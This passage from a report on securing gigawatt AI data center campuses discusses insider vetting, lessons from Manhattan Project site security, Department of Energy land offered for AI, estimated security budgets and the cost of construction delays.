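Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard computer technician with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023. His superiors had caught him looking at intelligence he didn't need, but he kept his access. His job is the closest match to that of a data center technician.

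These cases show that vetting can fail, but not how often, because nobody knows how many spies it turned away or deterred. AI companies also face threats from insiders. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents. According to US prosecutors, a colleague scanned the engineer's badge at the office while the engineer was in China. A mantrap that checks fingerprints would prevent that, but not stop an employee from copying files at his desk.

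### What monitoring and pairs add

The formula for finding a tampered rack in a sample also gives the chance that a group of people includes at least one foreign agent. The table assumes, for illustration, that without vetting 1 person in 1,000 would be an agent, and that vetting catches nine out of ten agents.

| Group | Without vetting | With vetting |
|---|---|---|
| 98 technicians, enough for one pair in each hall | 9% | 1% |
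| 700 operating staff | 50% | 7% |
| 10,500 builders | Almost 100% | 65% |

On these assumptions, even vetted builders would probably include an agent. Limiting access to a small group helps about as much as vetting. If only 98 people can enter the halls, that group poses less risk, even without vetting, than all the builders would after vetting.

Having technicians work in pairs should help even more. If agents are independent of one another, the chance that 98 unvetted technicians include two agents is only about 0.4%. But recruited insiders can recruit others. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who sold code keys to the Soviet Union for about 17 years, recruited his brother, his son and a Navy friend.

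Monitoring can catch people who become a risk after they are hired, but someone has to follow up on the alerts. The federal backlog of continuous-vetting alerts needing further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter, and contractors complain that they have no reliable timeline for resolving these alerts. A company with 700 staff would have far fewer alerts, but its managers would have to be willing to suspend a skilled technician over an unexplained debt, even when a data hall needed repairs.

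### Can private vetting be enough?

Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting framework the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they leave open whether any private system is enough for SL5. They require two people to approve sensitive operations, partly because private vetting has limits against sophisticated attackers.

The Task Force is therefore also developing a second path, a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides whom to trust. The Task Force expects this path to provide the strongest assurance, though it may require new laws. The partnership could give investigators access to intelligence files and might make polygraph tests and citizenship requirements legal for some jobs. But if the partnership kept the normal clearance rules, the company would have to wait months for each new employee and exclude most of its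 foreign staff.

A mix of government clearances and private vetting would suit an AI campus better. Guards, technicians and the crews who close up the walls could get government clearances, because the company can choose many of them a year ahead and few need the rare skills of an AI researcher. Researchers could go through private vetting and work from offices, barred from the data halls. A disloyal researcher could still steal ideas, but would need someone else's help to get a drive of model weights out of the building.

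## What the Manhattan Project sites show

People who want a secure national AI project often cite the Manhattan Project, the wartime US program that made the first atomic bombs, as a model. Between 1942 and 1945, the project used huge construction crews to build three guarded sites in secret. It met its goal in under three years, but Soviet spies worked at the sites.

### The three sites

| | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Hanford, Washington | Los Alamos, New Mexico |
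|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Enriching uranium | Making plutonium | Designing and building the bombs |
| Area | 92 square miles | About 670 square miles | About 84 square miles |
| Workforce | About 80,000 at its peak | About 39,000 in June 1944 | Several thousand |
| Timetable | Army took over the land from October 1942; last wartime uranium left in July 1945 | Construction began in March 1943; first reactor started in September 1944 | Army approved the site in November 1942; laboratory opened by April 1943 |
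| Cost to the end of 1945 | $1.2 billion | $390 million | $74 million |
| Military police | One company from July 1944 | One company from July 1944 | Up to 495 |

The military police numbers come from the Department of Energy's *Military Police*, which gives the size of a company as 62 to 190 soldiers. The total guard forces at Oak Ridge and Hanford were larger, because civilian guards also worked there.

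The whole Manhattan Project cost nearly $2 billion, or about $28 billion in today's money, which is less than the example campus would cost. The campus would also use a gigawatt of power, more than three times the roughly 300 megawatts that Oak Ridge drew at its peak. But it would need far fewer people, with a peak of 5,000 builders, a sixteenth of Oak Ridge's workforce.

Oak Ridge also had about 80 times as much land as the 3 square kilometers assumed for the example campus. Intruders had to cross miles of controlled land to reach a plant, whereas a transformer on an AI campus may stand 100 meters from a public road.

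Workers kept leaving, which the Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, blamed on isolation, poor housing, crowded transport, the security rules themselves and high wages elsewhere. Every replacement needed a background check. Tagg's *CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project* (2016), an Army article, reports 400,000 background investigations, about three times the number of jobs at the project's peak.

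The counterintelligence detachment responsible for these investigations grew from 162 people to 309. Even if all 309 had worked only on investigations for three years, each would have had to finish more than one a day. Other agencies helped, but most of the checks can't have been thorough. A Top Secret investigation today takes about 97 days.

### How the secrecy worked

The Army chose remote places and housed many workers on site. At Los Alamos, an outer fence enclosed the town and the laboratory, and an inner fence enclosed the main technical area. The inner fence was 9½ feet high, with barbed wire, an automatic alarm and 159 floodlights. Soldiers patrolled between the fences. Some rode horses at first, but this proved impractical.

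The military police had no security clearances. Once builders finished the inner fence at the end of 1943, they could enter the technical area only to escort an uncleared visitor. An AI campus could do the same to reduce the number of guards who need top-tier vetting, but a cleared person would still have to respond to alarms inside the data halls.

#### Dividing knowledge

Brigadier General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, relied most on compartmentalization, which meant telling people only what they needed for their own jobs. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, officials split plant blueprints so that no one person learned much about the whole, had suppliers make and assemble equipment in different places, and spread orders for raw materials among several firms. Most workers didn't know what their plant made, and officials gave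 those at one uranium plant a plausible but false explanation.

Scientists disliked compartmentalization. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, comparing the work to doing a difficult job with "three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard told Congress that better communication would have revealed a way to make enough uranium for bombs 18 months earlier. Groves thought the policy made people more efficient because it kept them focused on their own work. Both claims are hard to test because the project was run only once, but an 18-month delay would have been more than half of the project's wartime duration.

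A campus owner could copy some of this cheaply by showing subcontractors only their own part of the drawings. Few of them would then know which hall would hold the model weights or where its alarm cables ran, so it would be harder to plant a device in the right place.

#### Censoring the news

From June 1943, the government asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium and several other subjects. Project staff eventually checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for revealing stories. The government allowed local papers near Oak Ridge and Hanford to print some news about the sites, because total silence would have attracted attention. Los Alamos was isolated enough to keep out of the press, and the Army censored its residents' mail.

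Information leaked despite this system. The Federation of American Scientists article *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* quotes a declassified official history that counts more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorized people. Most seem to have been careless talk. Investigators traced a group of sermons in the South about uranium-235 to a harmless Bible college pamphlet.

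Nobody could hide an AI campus today the way the Manhattan Project hid its sites, because commercial satellites regularly photograph construction sites. An owner can keep the layout of the halls secret, but has to assume that every foreign intelligence service knows where they are.

#### Vetting people already at work

Groves later wrote that every decision on security, including clearances, had to be based on the need to finish the bomb, and that "speed of accomplishment was paramount". When an important scientist had a troubling background, project leaders weighed the risk against what that scientist could contribute.

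J. Robert Oppenheimer was the best-known case. Groves chose him to run Los Alamos in February 1943, although he had only an interim clearance and had donated to causes supported by Communists. In June, an Army counterintelligence officer concluded that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. In July, Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared, calling him "absolutely essential to the project".

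Clearing Oppenheimer worked out for the project, and no good evidence has emerged that he was a spy. The vetting had flagged him but let through several people who passed on the bomb's secrets. An AI company that makes exceptions for its best researchers would be taking the same kind of risk, without a general who could assign them counterintelligence agents as bodyguards.

### Did anyone sabotage the plants?

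According to the National Counterintelligence Center's account, which follows the Army's official history, counterintelligence staff investigated about 200 suspected cases of sabotage during the war but definitely established none as the work of enemy agents. Investigators never found out who drove nails through the rubber covering of important power cables at an Oak Ridge plant, though the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees. When the first large magnets at another Oak Ridge plant failed, engineers found dirt and rust in the cooling system and blamed the manufacturer.

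The only known interruption of the Manhattan Project by an enemy weapon was accidental. On March 10, 1945, a Japanese balloon bomb drifted into a power line connected to Hanford's supply. The bombs didn't explode, but the surge triggered safety devices that briefly shut down all three reactors. The balloon never came near the guards or the fence. An AI campus that depends on outside power lines has the same weakness, even if its own substation is well protected.

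The lack of sabotage is weaker evidence that the guards were effective than it seems. The claim that there was none comes from the Army's account of its own work, and the Army might have mistaken careful sabotage for an ordinary breakdown. More importantly, the Army found no sign that Germany or Japan was spying on the project. The Soviet Union was, but it was also fighting Germany and gained more by copying the bomb than by delaying it. A state competing with the United States in AI might want to steal a model and then disable the campus that trained it, so the wartime record can't show how well guards would protect a site from such an attack.

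### The spies inside

At least four people passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union from inside Los Alamos or Oak Ridge.

| Spy | Position | What he gave away | When he was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist with the British team at Los Alamos | Detailed knowledge of the bomb's design | 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Young physicist at Los Alamos | A description of the plutonium bomb | Publicly in the 1990s |
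| David Greenglass | Army sergeant and machinist at Los Alamos | Sketches of bomb parts | 1950 |
| George Koval | Soldier who monitored radiation at Oak Ridge | Information about production | Publicly in 2007 |

The Soviet spies at the Manhattan Project sites did not need to break in, because they had badges and real jobs and could meet their contacts elsewhere. American officials had relied on British assurances about one of them, Klaus Fuchs, so weak vetting in Britain left the whole project exposed. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design.

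Counterintelligence did better at the less isolated laboratories. By early 1943, agents knew that staff at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley were passing information to the Soviet vice consul through members of the Communist Party. By the time the FBI discovered a Soviet agent with contacts at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, in April 1944, he had already obtained a good deal of technical information. But at Los Alamos, the most closely guarded of the three sites, counterintelligence did not learn of the spying until after the war.

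Several of the earlier discoveries came from watching foreign officials and their contacts. A company can search its staff and watch its networks, but it can't tap a consulate's phones or follow a foreign intelligence officer around Chicago, so it needs the government to tell it when a foreign service is approaching its employees.

The government also had unusual ways to deal with suspects. Berkeley fired them, and the Army drafted some into posts where it could watch them. The Army sent one man dismissed from the Chicago laboratory, a reserve officer, to northern Canada, where security officials found highly classified material in his baggage and confiscated it. He had carried it out of the laboratory, a kind of theft that exit searches at a data hall should prevent.

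### What people want the analogy to prove

In AI debates, "Manhattan Project" can mean a lot of money, a government takeover, a secure site, or a national effort to beat a rival. *America's Superintelligence Project* gives two prominent examples. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI more capable than humans might arrive within the decade. He expected the government to seriously consider proposals such as locking down or nationalizing AI research once it recognized what was happening.

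In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI use the comparison to argue for a new gigawatt data center with security designed in from the start, because they say this kind of security cannot be added later. They warned in April 2025 that construction might have to begin within months.

The Manhattan Project added much of its security after work had begun. Los Alamos ran for about eight months before builders finished its inner fence. The Army set up the special counterintelligence detachment in December 1943, more than a year after work began at Oak Ridge, and sent the military police companies to Oak Ridge and Hanford the following summer. The Harrises' argument about a data center can still hold, because a company can add fences and guards to a working site much more easily than shielded walls. The late start also did not cause all the losses of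 secrets, since Greenglass and Fuchs both worked at Los Alamos after the inner fence was complete.

They also think China's intelligence services have almost certainly penetrated every leading US AI company. Their evidence relies heavily on anonymous interviews, so outsiders can't check much of it. If they are right, a new campus would protect the weights from strangers, but some of the spies would already be on staff when it opened unless the project also changed how it chose people.

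### Where the comparison fails

The best lesson from the three sites is that guards and fences are compatible with rapid construction. At Oak Ridge, plants ran while thousands of people built others nearby, much as Abilene's first halls have operated during construction of the rest. A controlled perimeter was still possible with a workforce sixteen times the size of the example campus's. But the Manhattan Project relied on powers and conditions that an AI company doesn't have.

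#### Wartime powers

The government forced more than 1,000 families off the Oak Ridge land, most with six weeks' notice and some with only two. Its employment service could send applicants to the project before showing them any other job. Workers who quit while they were still needed could be kept out of other jobs for 60 days. When electricians were scarce, the project borrowed them from other employers for 90 days at a time.

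The National Labor Relations Board also put security ahead of ordinary labor law, agreeing to hold back union elections at project sites because public hearings might have revealed secrets. By contrast, an AI company has to persuade electricians to accept searches and escorts when they can leave for another campus that pays the same and lets them keep their phones.

#### Public money and no customers

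The government owned the plants and usually paid contractors their costs plus a fixed fee, so contractors had no reason to skip a security measure to protect their profits, though Groves still cared most about speed. He could also hide the project's cost from most of Congress. Senior officials did not brief the leaders of the House until February 1944, when the project needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year.

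Manhattan Project security staff checked contractors' stock market filings for revealing details. An AI company that raises tens of billions of dollars from investors has to tell them a lot about what it is building.

The Manhattan Project also had only one customer, and its product left Oak Ridge in a small number of guarded shipments. A commercial AI campus sends answers to strangers every second. The SL5 draft's protected network, which serves only the company's own staff, is closer to the wartime arrangement.

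#### Heads and files

Someone could carry the bomb's design out of Los Alamos in their memory. Nobody can memorize 2 terabytes of model weights, so a thief has to take them out on a drive, which guards can search for, or over the network, where a tight cap on outbound data can stop them. In this respect, weights are more like the uranium than the design. But stealing uranium reduced the stock, which an inventory might reveal, while copying weights leaves the originals in place.

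The comparison with the Manhattan Project works much better for research secrets. Groves tried to protect them by separating researchers from one another, but secrets still leaked from Los Alamos. AI companies would probably find this separation even harder to accept, because their researchers work in small teams that constantly reuse each other's code and results.

### The same federal land, offered for AI

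In April 2025, the Department of Energy, which inherited the nuclear sites, identified 16 of its properties as possible locations for AI data centers. The sites it later chose include several from the Cold War and one from the Manhattan Project.

| Site | Nuclear history | AI plan | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Manhattan Project uranium | Two possible locations, promoted in October 2025 | Department not accepting the proposals it had requested (August 2026) |
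| Paducah, Kentucky | Uranium enrichment from the 1950s to 2013 | 1.8 gigawatts, $100 billion | Developer chosen in July 2026; completion expected in 2031 or 2032 |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Cold War uranium enrichment | 10 gigawatts | Partnership announced in March 2026 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Tritium and plutonium for weapons | 1 gigawatt | Company chosen for lease talks in July 2026; no final lease |

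Oak Ridge is the only Manhattan Project site in the table, and the only site listed where plans have stalled. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the Department of Energy has shifted its attention to Ohio and Kentucky.

At the Paducah announcement, Congressman Andy Barr linked the site's part in winning the Cold War to the AI race with China, according to WKMS's *$100B data center, gas-fired power plant to be developed* (2026). Unlike in the wartime arrangement, the investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate the data center, and private partners will pay for it.

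The old nuclear sites mainly offer land and infrastructure. Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky* quotes the partners as saying that Paducah already has transmission capacity, water, fiber and roads. The site covers about 3,550 acres, almost five times the area of the example campus. That much land could reduce the need for shielding and give guards more time to respond.

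A data center on federal land doesn't automatically get federal protection. Savannah River already has armed guards for its nuclear work, but a lease would have to specify whether they also defend a private data center. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* lists a security review among the steps still needed before the NNSA can sign a lease.

Cleanup of old nuclear land also brings outside workers close to a campus. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data center and gas power complex* (2026) reports that cleanup at Paducah is expected to last until 2065, so demolition crews and their trucks could be working near the data halls for more than 30 years after the last one opens.

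The job figures suggest that Paducah's planners have an ordinary commercial campus in mind. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) predicts about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. The example campus, scaled up to 1.8 gigawatts, would have a similar number of builders at peak (9,000) but more than twice as many permanent staff (1,260). Much of that gap could be the guards and the pairs of technicians that the example campus includes for SL5. The department's count might also leave out federal guards or tenants' employees.

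In July, Brookfield was still discussing who would use the space at Paducah, so it is not yet known whether the site will hold model weights that a state would want to steal.

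## A security budget for a one-gigawatt campus

Strict protection for the whole example campus would add roughly $1.5 billion to $8 billion to its construction cost. Protecting only one of its ten halls would add $0.2 billion to $1 billion. The ranges are wide because some of the most expensive parts have no public price.

### What a gigawatt costs

Estimates of capital cost range from $30 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, partly because some count IT power and others count facility power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power but typically $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

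A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Epoch AI counts IT power as 1.14 times server power, so this equals $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The estimate has therefore barely changed, and most of the apparent 14% fall comes from the difference in units.

The generation of chips matters more. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the broker Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt with Blackwell chips, or $5.9 million per rack, including $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. In June 2026, Bernstein estimated $47 billion for Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, according to 許's report in the Taiwanese financial press, *建1GW AI資料中心要470億美元！伯恩斯坦揭露輝達Vera Rubin天價建置成本*. Infrastructure is about $15 billion in both estimates, so the whole increase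 is in the computing hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* cites a similar estimate from Morgan Stanley that a Vera Rubin rack costs almost twice as much as its predecessor.

The highest figures come from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips. In June, he said a gigawatt cost $50 billion to $60 billion and would soon cost $80 billion to $100 billion, according to El Financiero's *¿Cuánto cuesta construir una ‘fábrica de IA’?* (2026). In October, he gave a figure of $50 billion, which includes land, power, the building, cooling and computing equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*.

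| Estimate for one gigawatt | Chips, servers and networks | Building, land, power and cooling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, facility power | $20.5 billion | $9.5 billion | $30 billion |
| Bernstein, 2025 (Blackwell) | $20 billion | $15 billion | $35 billion |
| Bernstein, 2026 (Vera Rubin) | $32 billion | $15 billion | $47 billion |
| Nvidia, October 2026 | No split given | No split given | $50 billion |

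At Bernstein's price of $5.9 million per rack, including infrastructure, the example campus's 5,600 racks of Blackwell chips would cost $33 billion. The assumed $40 billion could be up to $10 billion too high or, if Huang's June figure is right, $20 billion too low. A Vera Rubin campus could cost far more, but at Bernstein's figure of 3,557 racks per gigawatt, it would hold only about 256,000 accelerators.

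Epoch AI and Bernstein's newer estimate both attribute about two thirds of capital cost to computing hardware. For the example campus, that is $27 billion, which leaves $13 billion for everything else. Analysys Mason (2026) estimates that the building accounts for about 15% of capital cost, or $6 billion here, so land, power and cooling would cost the other $7 billion. McKinsey expects 15% of global AI infrastructure investment to go to land, materials and site development, and 25% to power and related equipment. With those shares, the campus would spend $10 billion on power and $24 billion on computing hardware.

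### What operators already spend

A common rule of thumb is to reserve 1% to 1.5% of a data center's build budget for physical security. *Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025), a paper for the Security Industry Association, calls the rule outdated and says many projects now need more. Its chart of the build budget covers land, the building, power, cooling, fire suppression and security, but no chips or servers. The rule therefore applies to the $13 billion the example campus costs without chips and servers, not its $40 billion total, and gives a security budget of $130 million to $195 million.

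Dunton also says that physical security gets 5% or less of build budgets, and sometimes less than 1% when major companies build at scale. On the example campus, 5% would be $650 million. These figures draw on the experience of operators, installers and manufacturers, and the paper gives no data to support them. They may also cover different things, because builders usually budget for fences and gates as construction work, separately from cameras and alarms.

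Yearly spending is even less clear. Epoch AI's detailed model of data center operating costs has no separate line for security. A reasonable guess is that an ordinary gigawatt campus has 15 guard posts, which would cost $11 million a year at Fort St. Vrain's full cost per post. The campus would also need about 30 technicians to handle 100 repairs a day, which would cost $9 million a year at $300,000 per technician.

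Operators want to rely less on guards, according to Dunton, and some users say that AI analytics have cut false alarms by up to 90%. On the example campus's fence, a 90% cut would mean one false alarm about every three hours instead of every 20 minutes. The software would be cheap to add, but SL5 would still require armed guards and technicians working in pairs.

### Two budgets

The smaller budget covers a one-hall enclave with 40,000 accelerators in 560 racks, plus guards and sensors to protect the rest of the site against sabotage. The larger budget covers applying the strict rules to all ten halls. Both include only costs beyond what an ordinary campus would spend.

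These are the inputs for the whole campus:

| Item | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Hall construction | $309 extra per square foot, without radio shielding | $618 with radio shielding, plus a 59% overrun |
| Rack enclosures | MIRI's upper price for parts | $500,000 per rack |
| Vetting and escorting builders | $13 per square foot, the NSA's rate | 500 escorts for two years at $300,000 a year each |
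| Fences, sensors, alarms and mantraps | Another 1% of $13 billion | Another 4% of $13 billion |
| Spare accelerators | None; technicians make repairs every day | 5,000 at $100,000 each, for quarterly visits |
| Guards | 50 posts at Fort St. Vrain's cost | 50 posts at the NNSA's cost |
| Technicians | One pair always in each hall | Two pairs always in each hall |
| Replacing accelerators that can't go back to the manufacturer | No extra cost | 20,000 a year at $40,000 each |
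| Vetting operating staff | Private interviews for 700 people | The same, plus clearances for new staff and their pay while they wait |
| Upkeep | 2% of construction cost a year, without spares | The same |

Most of the enclave's costs are a tenth of these. It still needs 32 guard posts because the gates, alarm center, patrols and response team have to cover the entire site. The enclave budget also assumes vetting for about 100 people and half the spending on fences and sensors. Both figures are guesses, as is the 2% for upkeep.

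| Added construction cost, $ million | Enclave, low | Enclave, high | Whole campus, low | Whole campus, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall construction | 120 | 390 | 1,240 | 3,930 |
| Rack enclosures | 10 | 280 | 100 | 2,800 |
| Vetting and escorting builders | 5 | 30 | 50 | 300 |
| Fences, sensors, alarms and mantraps | 65 | 260 | 130 | 520 |
| Spare accelerators | 0 | 50 | 0 | 500 |
| **Total** | **200** | **1,010** | **1,520** | **8,050** |
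| Share of $40 billion | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4% | 20% |

| Added running cost, $ million a year | Enclave, low | Enclave, high | Whole campus, low | Whole campus, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards | 12 | 37 | 25 | 63 |
| Technicians | 2 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Replacement accelerators | 0 | 80 | 0 | 800 |
| Vetting operating staff | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Upkeep | 4 | 19 | 30 | 150 |
| **Total** | **18** | **142** | **77** | **1,073** |

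The low budgets would not meet the SL5 draft as written, because they leave out radio shielding around the halls and use MIRI's cheaper enclosures, which allow some leakage. They show what the protection might cost if the Task Force relaxed those requirements.

To combine construction and running costs, an owner can convert the construction cost into a yearly charge that repays it with interest. Epoch AI uses 13% a year for buildings and 24% for servers, which wear out sooner. At those rates, construction and running costs together would be about $45 million to $280 million a year for the enclave, and $275 million to $2.2 billion for the whole campus.

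In Epoch AI's model, an ordinary data center costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt of IT power, including capital. The example campus has about 770 megawatts, so it would cost $6.5 billion a year. The enclave would raise that cost by about 1–4%, and full protection would raise it by 4–33%.

The cost is much larger relative to the spending of a developer that pays for the buildings but not the chips. Without the spare accelerators, protecting the whole campus would add 12% to 58% to the developer's $13 billion, compared with the 1% to 1.5% in the old rule. Protecting only the enclave would still add 1.5% to 7%. A developer is unlikely to spend that much unless the tenant asks for it and pays.

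### What drives the totals

Hall construction and rack enclosures account for more than 80% of the gap between the low and high construction costs for the whole campus. Their costs would probably rise or fall together, because both depend on how much shielding the final standard requires. Construction would cost an extra $3.2 billion, or 8% of $40 billion, if all the halls had radio shielding without a cost overrun, rack enclosures cost $100,000 each, and everything else stayed at its low value.

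| Input | Difference between low and high, whole campus | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rack enclosures | $2.7 billion | Illustrative price |
| Hall construction | $2.7 billion | Army guidance from 2012, one NSA building and one project's overrun |
| Replacement accelerators | $800 million a year | Illustrative price and a rough failure rate |
| Spare accelerators | $500 million | Illustrative price and a rough failure rate |
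| Fences, sensors, alarms and mantraps | $390 million | Dunton's percentages |
| Guards | $38 million a year | A real contract and a federal budget |
| Vetting operating staff | $8 million a year | Mostly official prices |

Replacement accelerators affect the budget far more than the best-documented inputs, which hardly change it. At the high estimate, replacements would cost $4 billion over five years, slightly more than the high estimate for hall construction. A supply contract that lets the operator keep or destroy failed parts could therefore save more money than any change to the guard force.

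Hall construction could cost more than the high value. The estimate starts from the price of an ordinary office, $442 per square foot, but the example campus's buildings cost $6 billion, or $1,500 per square foot. Applying the Army's percentage for shielded construction to the higher price would give $8.4 billion instead of $2.5 billion. That is probably too high, because a layer of foil costs about the same in a cheap building as in an expensive one, but nobody has published the price of a shielded hall of this size.

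The number of protected halls affects the budget as much as any price does. Each hall after the first adds about $150 million to $780 million to construction, so a company that trains its models in six halls would pay $0.9 billion to $4.9 billion. The one-hall budget excludes hardened construction for any other halls on the protected network.

The campus's capital cost mostly affects security's percentage of the total. Full protection would add 5% to 27% to the cost of a $30 billion campus and about 3% to 13% to that of a $60 billion one. Security could become a smaller share of the cost with newer hardware, because each rack costs more and a gigawatt powers fewer of them. Enclosing 3,557 racks instead of 5,600, at $500,000 each, would cost about $1 billion less.

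### What the budgets leave out

The SL5 draft leaves open how strictly power and cooling must be separated between Red Zones. If separate equipment added 10% to the $7 billion for land, power and cooling, it would cost $700 million. The draft also calls for a physically separate area where incoming data is held for screening, and for two encryption devices from different suppliers on each network link between facilities. The budgets do not include these two items or secure offices for researchers.

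Inspecting all 400,000 original accelerators for 20 minutes each would be a smaller expense, about $22 million if each inspector costs $300,000 a year.

Delays could cost more than any of these. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its lifetime.

No published study appears to price SL5 for a whole campus. Thiergart and colleagues mainly address which controls a company needs, and RAND's summary of its SIDC design gives no price. The American Security Project's $2 billion estimate for the whole country would pay for strict protection at only a single gigawatt campus, even at the low estimate of that protection's cost. Twenty-five such campuses would need about $38 billion for construction alone, or $5 billion if each protected only one hall.

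## Construction speed and the cost of delay

A security budget of $1.5 billion to $8 billion for the example campus does not include the cost of opening late. If security work delayed the opening by a few months, that could cost as much as the protection. AI companies are also used to building much faster than governments build classified facilities.

### How long construction takes

SpaceXAI built its first Colossus data center, in Memphis, in 122 days. The company says others had told it to expect 24 months, according to the investment firm BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). At 750,000 square feet, Colossus has almost the same floor area as the Fort Meade building that the NSA expects to take 52 months. The comparison overstates SpaceXAI's speed advantage because the company moved into an existing factory, while the NSA is building a SCIF from the ground up.

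| Project | Time from start to use | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 4 months | AI data center in a former factory |
| Colossus 2 | 12 months to reach 1 gigawatt (company's projection) | AI campus |
| Stargate Abilene | About 15 months to the first running building, about 29 to roughly 1 gigawatt | AI campus |
| Utah Data Center | 33 months planned, then delays from electrical failures | 65-megawatt NSA data center |
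| US embassy in Moscow | 40 months | Partial demolition and rebuilding |
| NSA building, Fort Meade | 52 months planned | Operations building, all SCIF |

None of the three government projects shows how much of its time was spent on security. Their owners also had less reason to hurry than a company with billions of dollars of chips on order.

The AI campuses that Epoch AI tracked in November 2025 took, or were expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years to reach 1 gigawatt of facility power. Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing or construction, so these times can leave out earlier design work. A company could settle much of its security design during that earlier work without delaying the opening.

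AI campuses also run late for ordinary reasons. A year ago, Epoch AI forecast when five of them would reach 1 gigawatt. The right-hand column shows Epoch AI's latest estimates of IT power, scaled by its usual multipliers.

| Campus | Forecast date for 1 gigawatt | Facility power in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | About 1,240 MW |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | About 1,320 MW |
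| Microsoft Fayetteville (Fairwater Atlanta) | March 2026 | Less than Prometheus |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 810–950 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 990–1,150 MW |

Two of the five campuses have probably missed their dates, and Abilene may have too, but the estimates are too rough to be sure. For example, Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts of IT power on one page and 946 on another, and it is unclear whether the site grew or the estimate changed. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin has also been delayed. Epoch AI expected it to be fully running by September 2027 but now projects the second quarter of 2028, seven to nine months later.

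#### The 2028/2029 target

The SL5 Task Force is targeting 2028 or 2029. At the speeds Epoch AI reports, a gigawatt campus due at the end of 2028 has to break ground between mid-2025 and the end of 2027. Companies are therefore already building halls for that date, but the draft standard does not yet specify how much shielding a hall needs.

Thiergart and colleagues allow six months for switching to SL5, but a Top Secret clearance takes eight, so even the vetting would have to start before the decision to switch. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that on the default path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

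### What a month of delay costs

If the owner writes off the example campus's $40 billion over five years, each month costs

$40 billion / 60 = $670 million

Leaving a data center idle for a month costs nearly as much as running it, because switching off the chips saves little. The Institute for Progress (IFP) calculated that a data center with Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $11,250 a year per chip over four years, and that electricity added about 5% to that. An idle chip doesn't wear out, but it loses value as manufacturers release better ones each year.

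Delay costs much less before the company has paid for the chips. Land, buildings, power and cooling make up $13 billion of the total, and at Epoch AI's rate of 13% a year, that money costs about $140 million a month.

| Cost of each month of delay | Whole campus | One hall of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Security work keeps pace with construction | Nothing | Nothing |
| Halls finish late, chips not yet paid for | $140 million | $14 million |
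| Chips are installed but idle | $670 million | $67 million |

These figures leave out lost profits, and the middle row assumes that the company can postpone its chip order without a penalty. As a check, the Carnegie Endowment's estimate for a 100-megawatt site, multiplied by ten, comes to more than $5 billion for a year's delay, compared with $8 billion in the bottom row.

The construction part of the whole-campus security budget equals the cost of leaving the chips idle for 2 to 12 months. For the one-hall enclave, it equals the cost of 3 to 15 months of idle chips if only that hall is idle. But if the company can't start a training run without the protected hall, the entire campus sits idle, and a delay of nine days to six weeks would cost as much as the enclave.

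The most likely cause of delay may be waiting to install the racks until workers have closed and searched the hall. At Abilene, workers installed them about three months before the interior was finished. If waiting made every hall open three months late with its chips already paid for, the delay would cost $200 million per hall, or $2 billion for the campus, which is more than the low estimate for all the security construction. The company could avoid most of this cost by starting the interiors earlier or having the chips delivered later.

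The cost of falling behind competitors is harder to estimate. According to Epoch AI, the largest site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025. If the largest site's computing power keeps doubling every seven months, a campus designed to match it would open with half the computing power of the then-largest site if it were seven months late, and about 30% if it were a year late.

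Delay is still expensive after a campus opens. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack and recovering from it. If a manager suspects that someone has tampered with a data hall, keeping it closed for a search would cost about $2 million a day.

### Designing security in or adding it later

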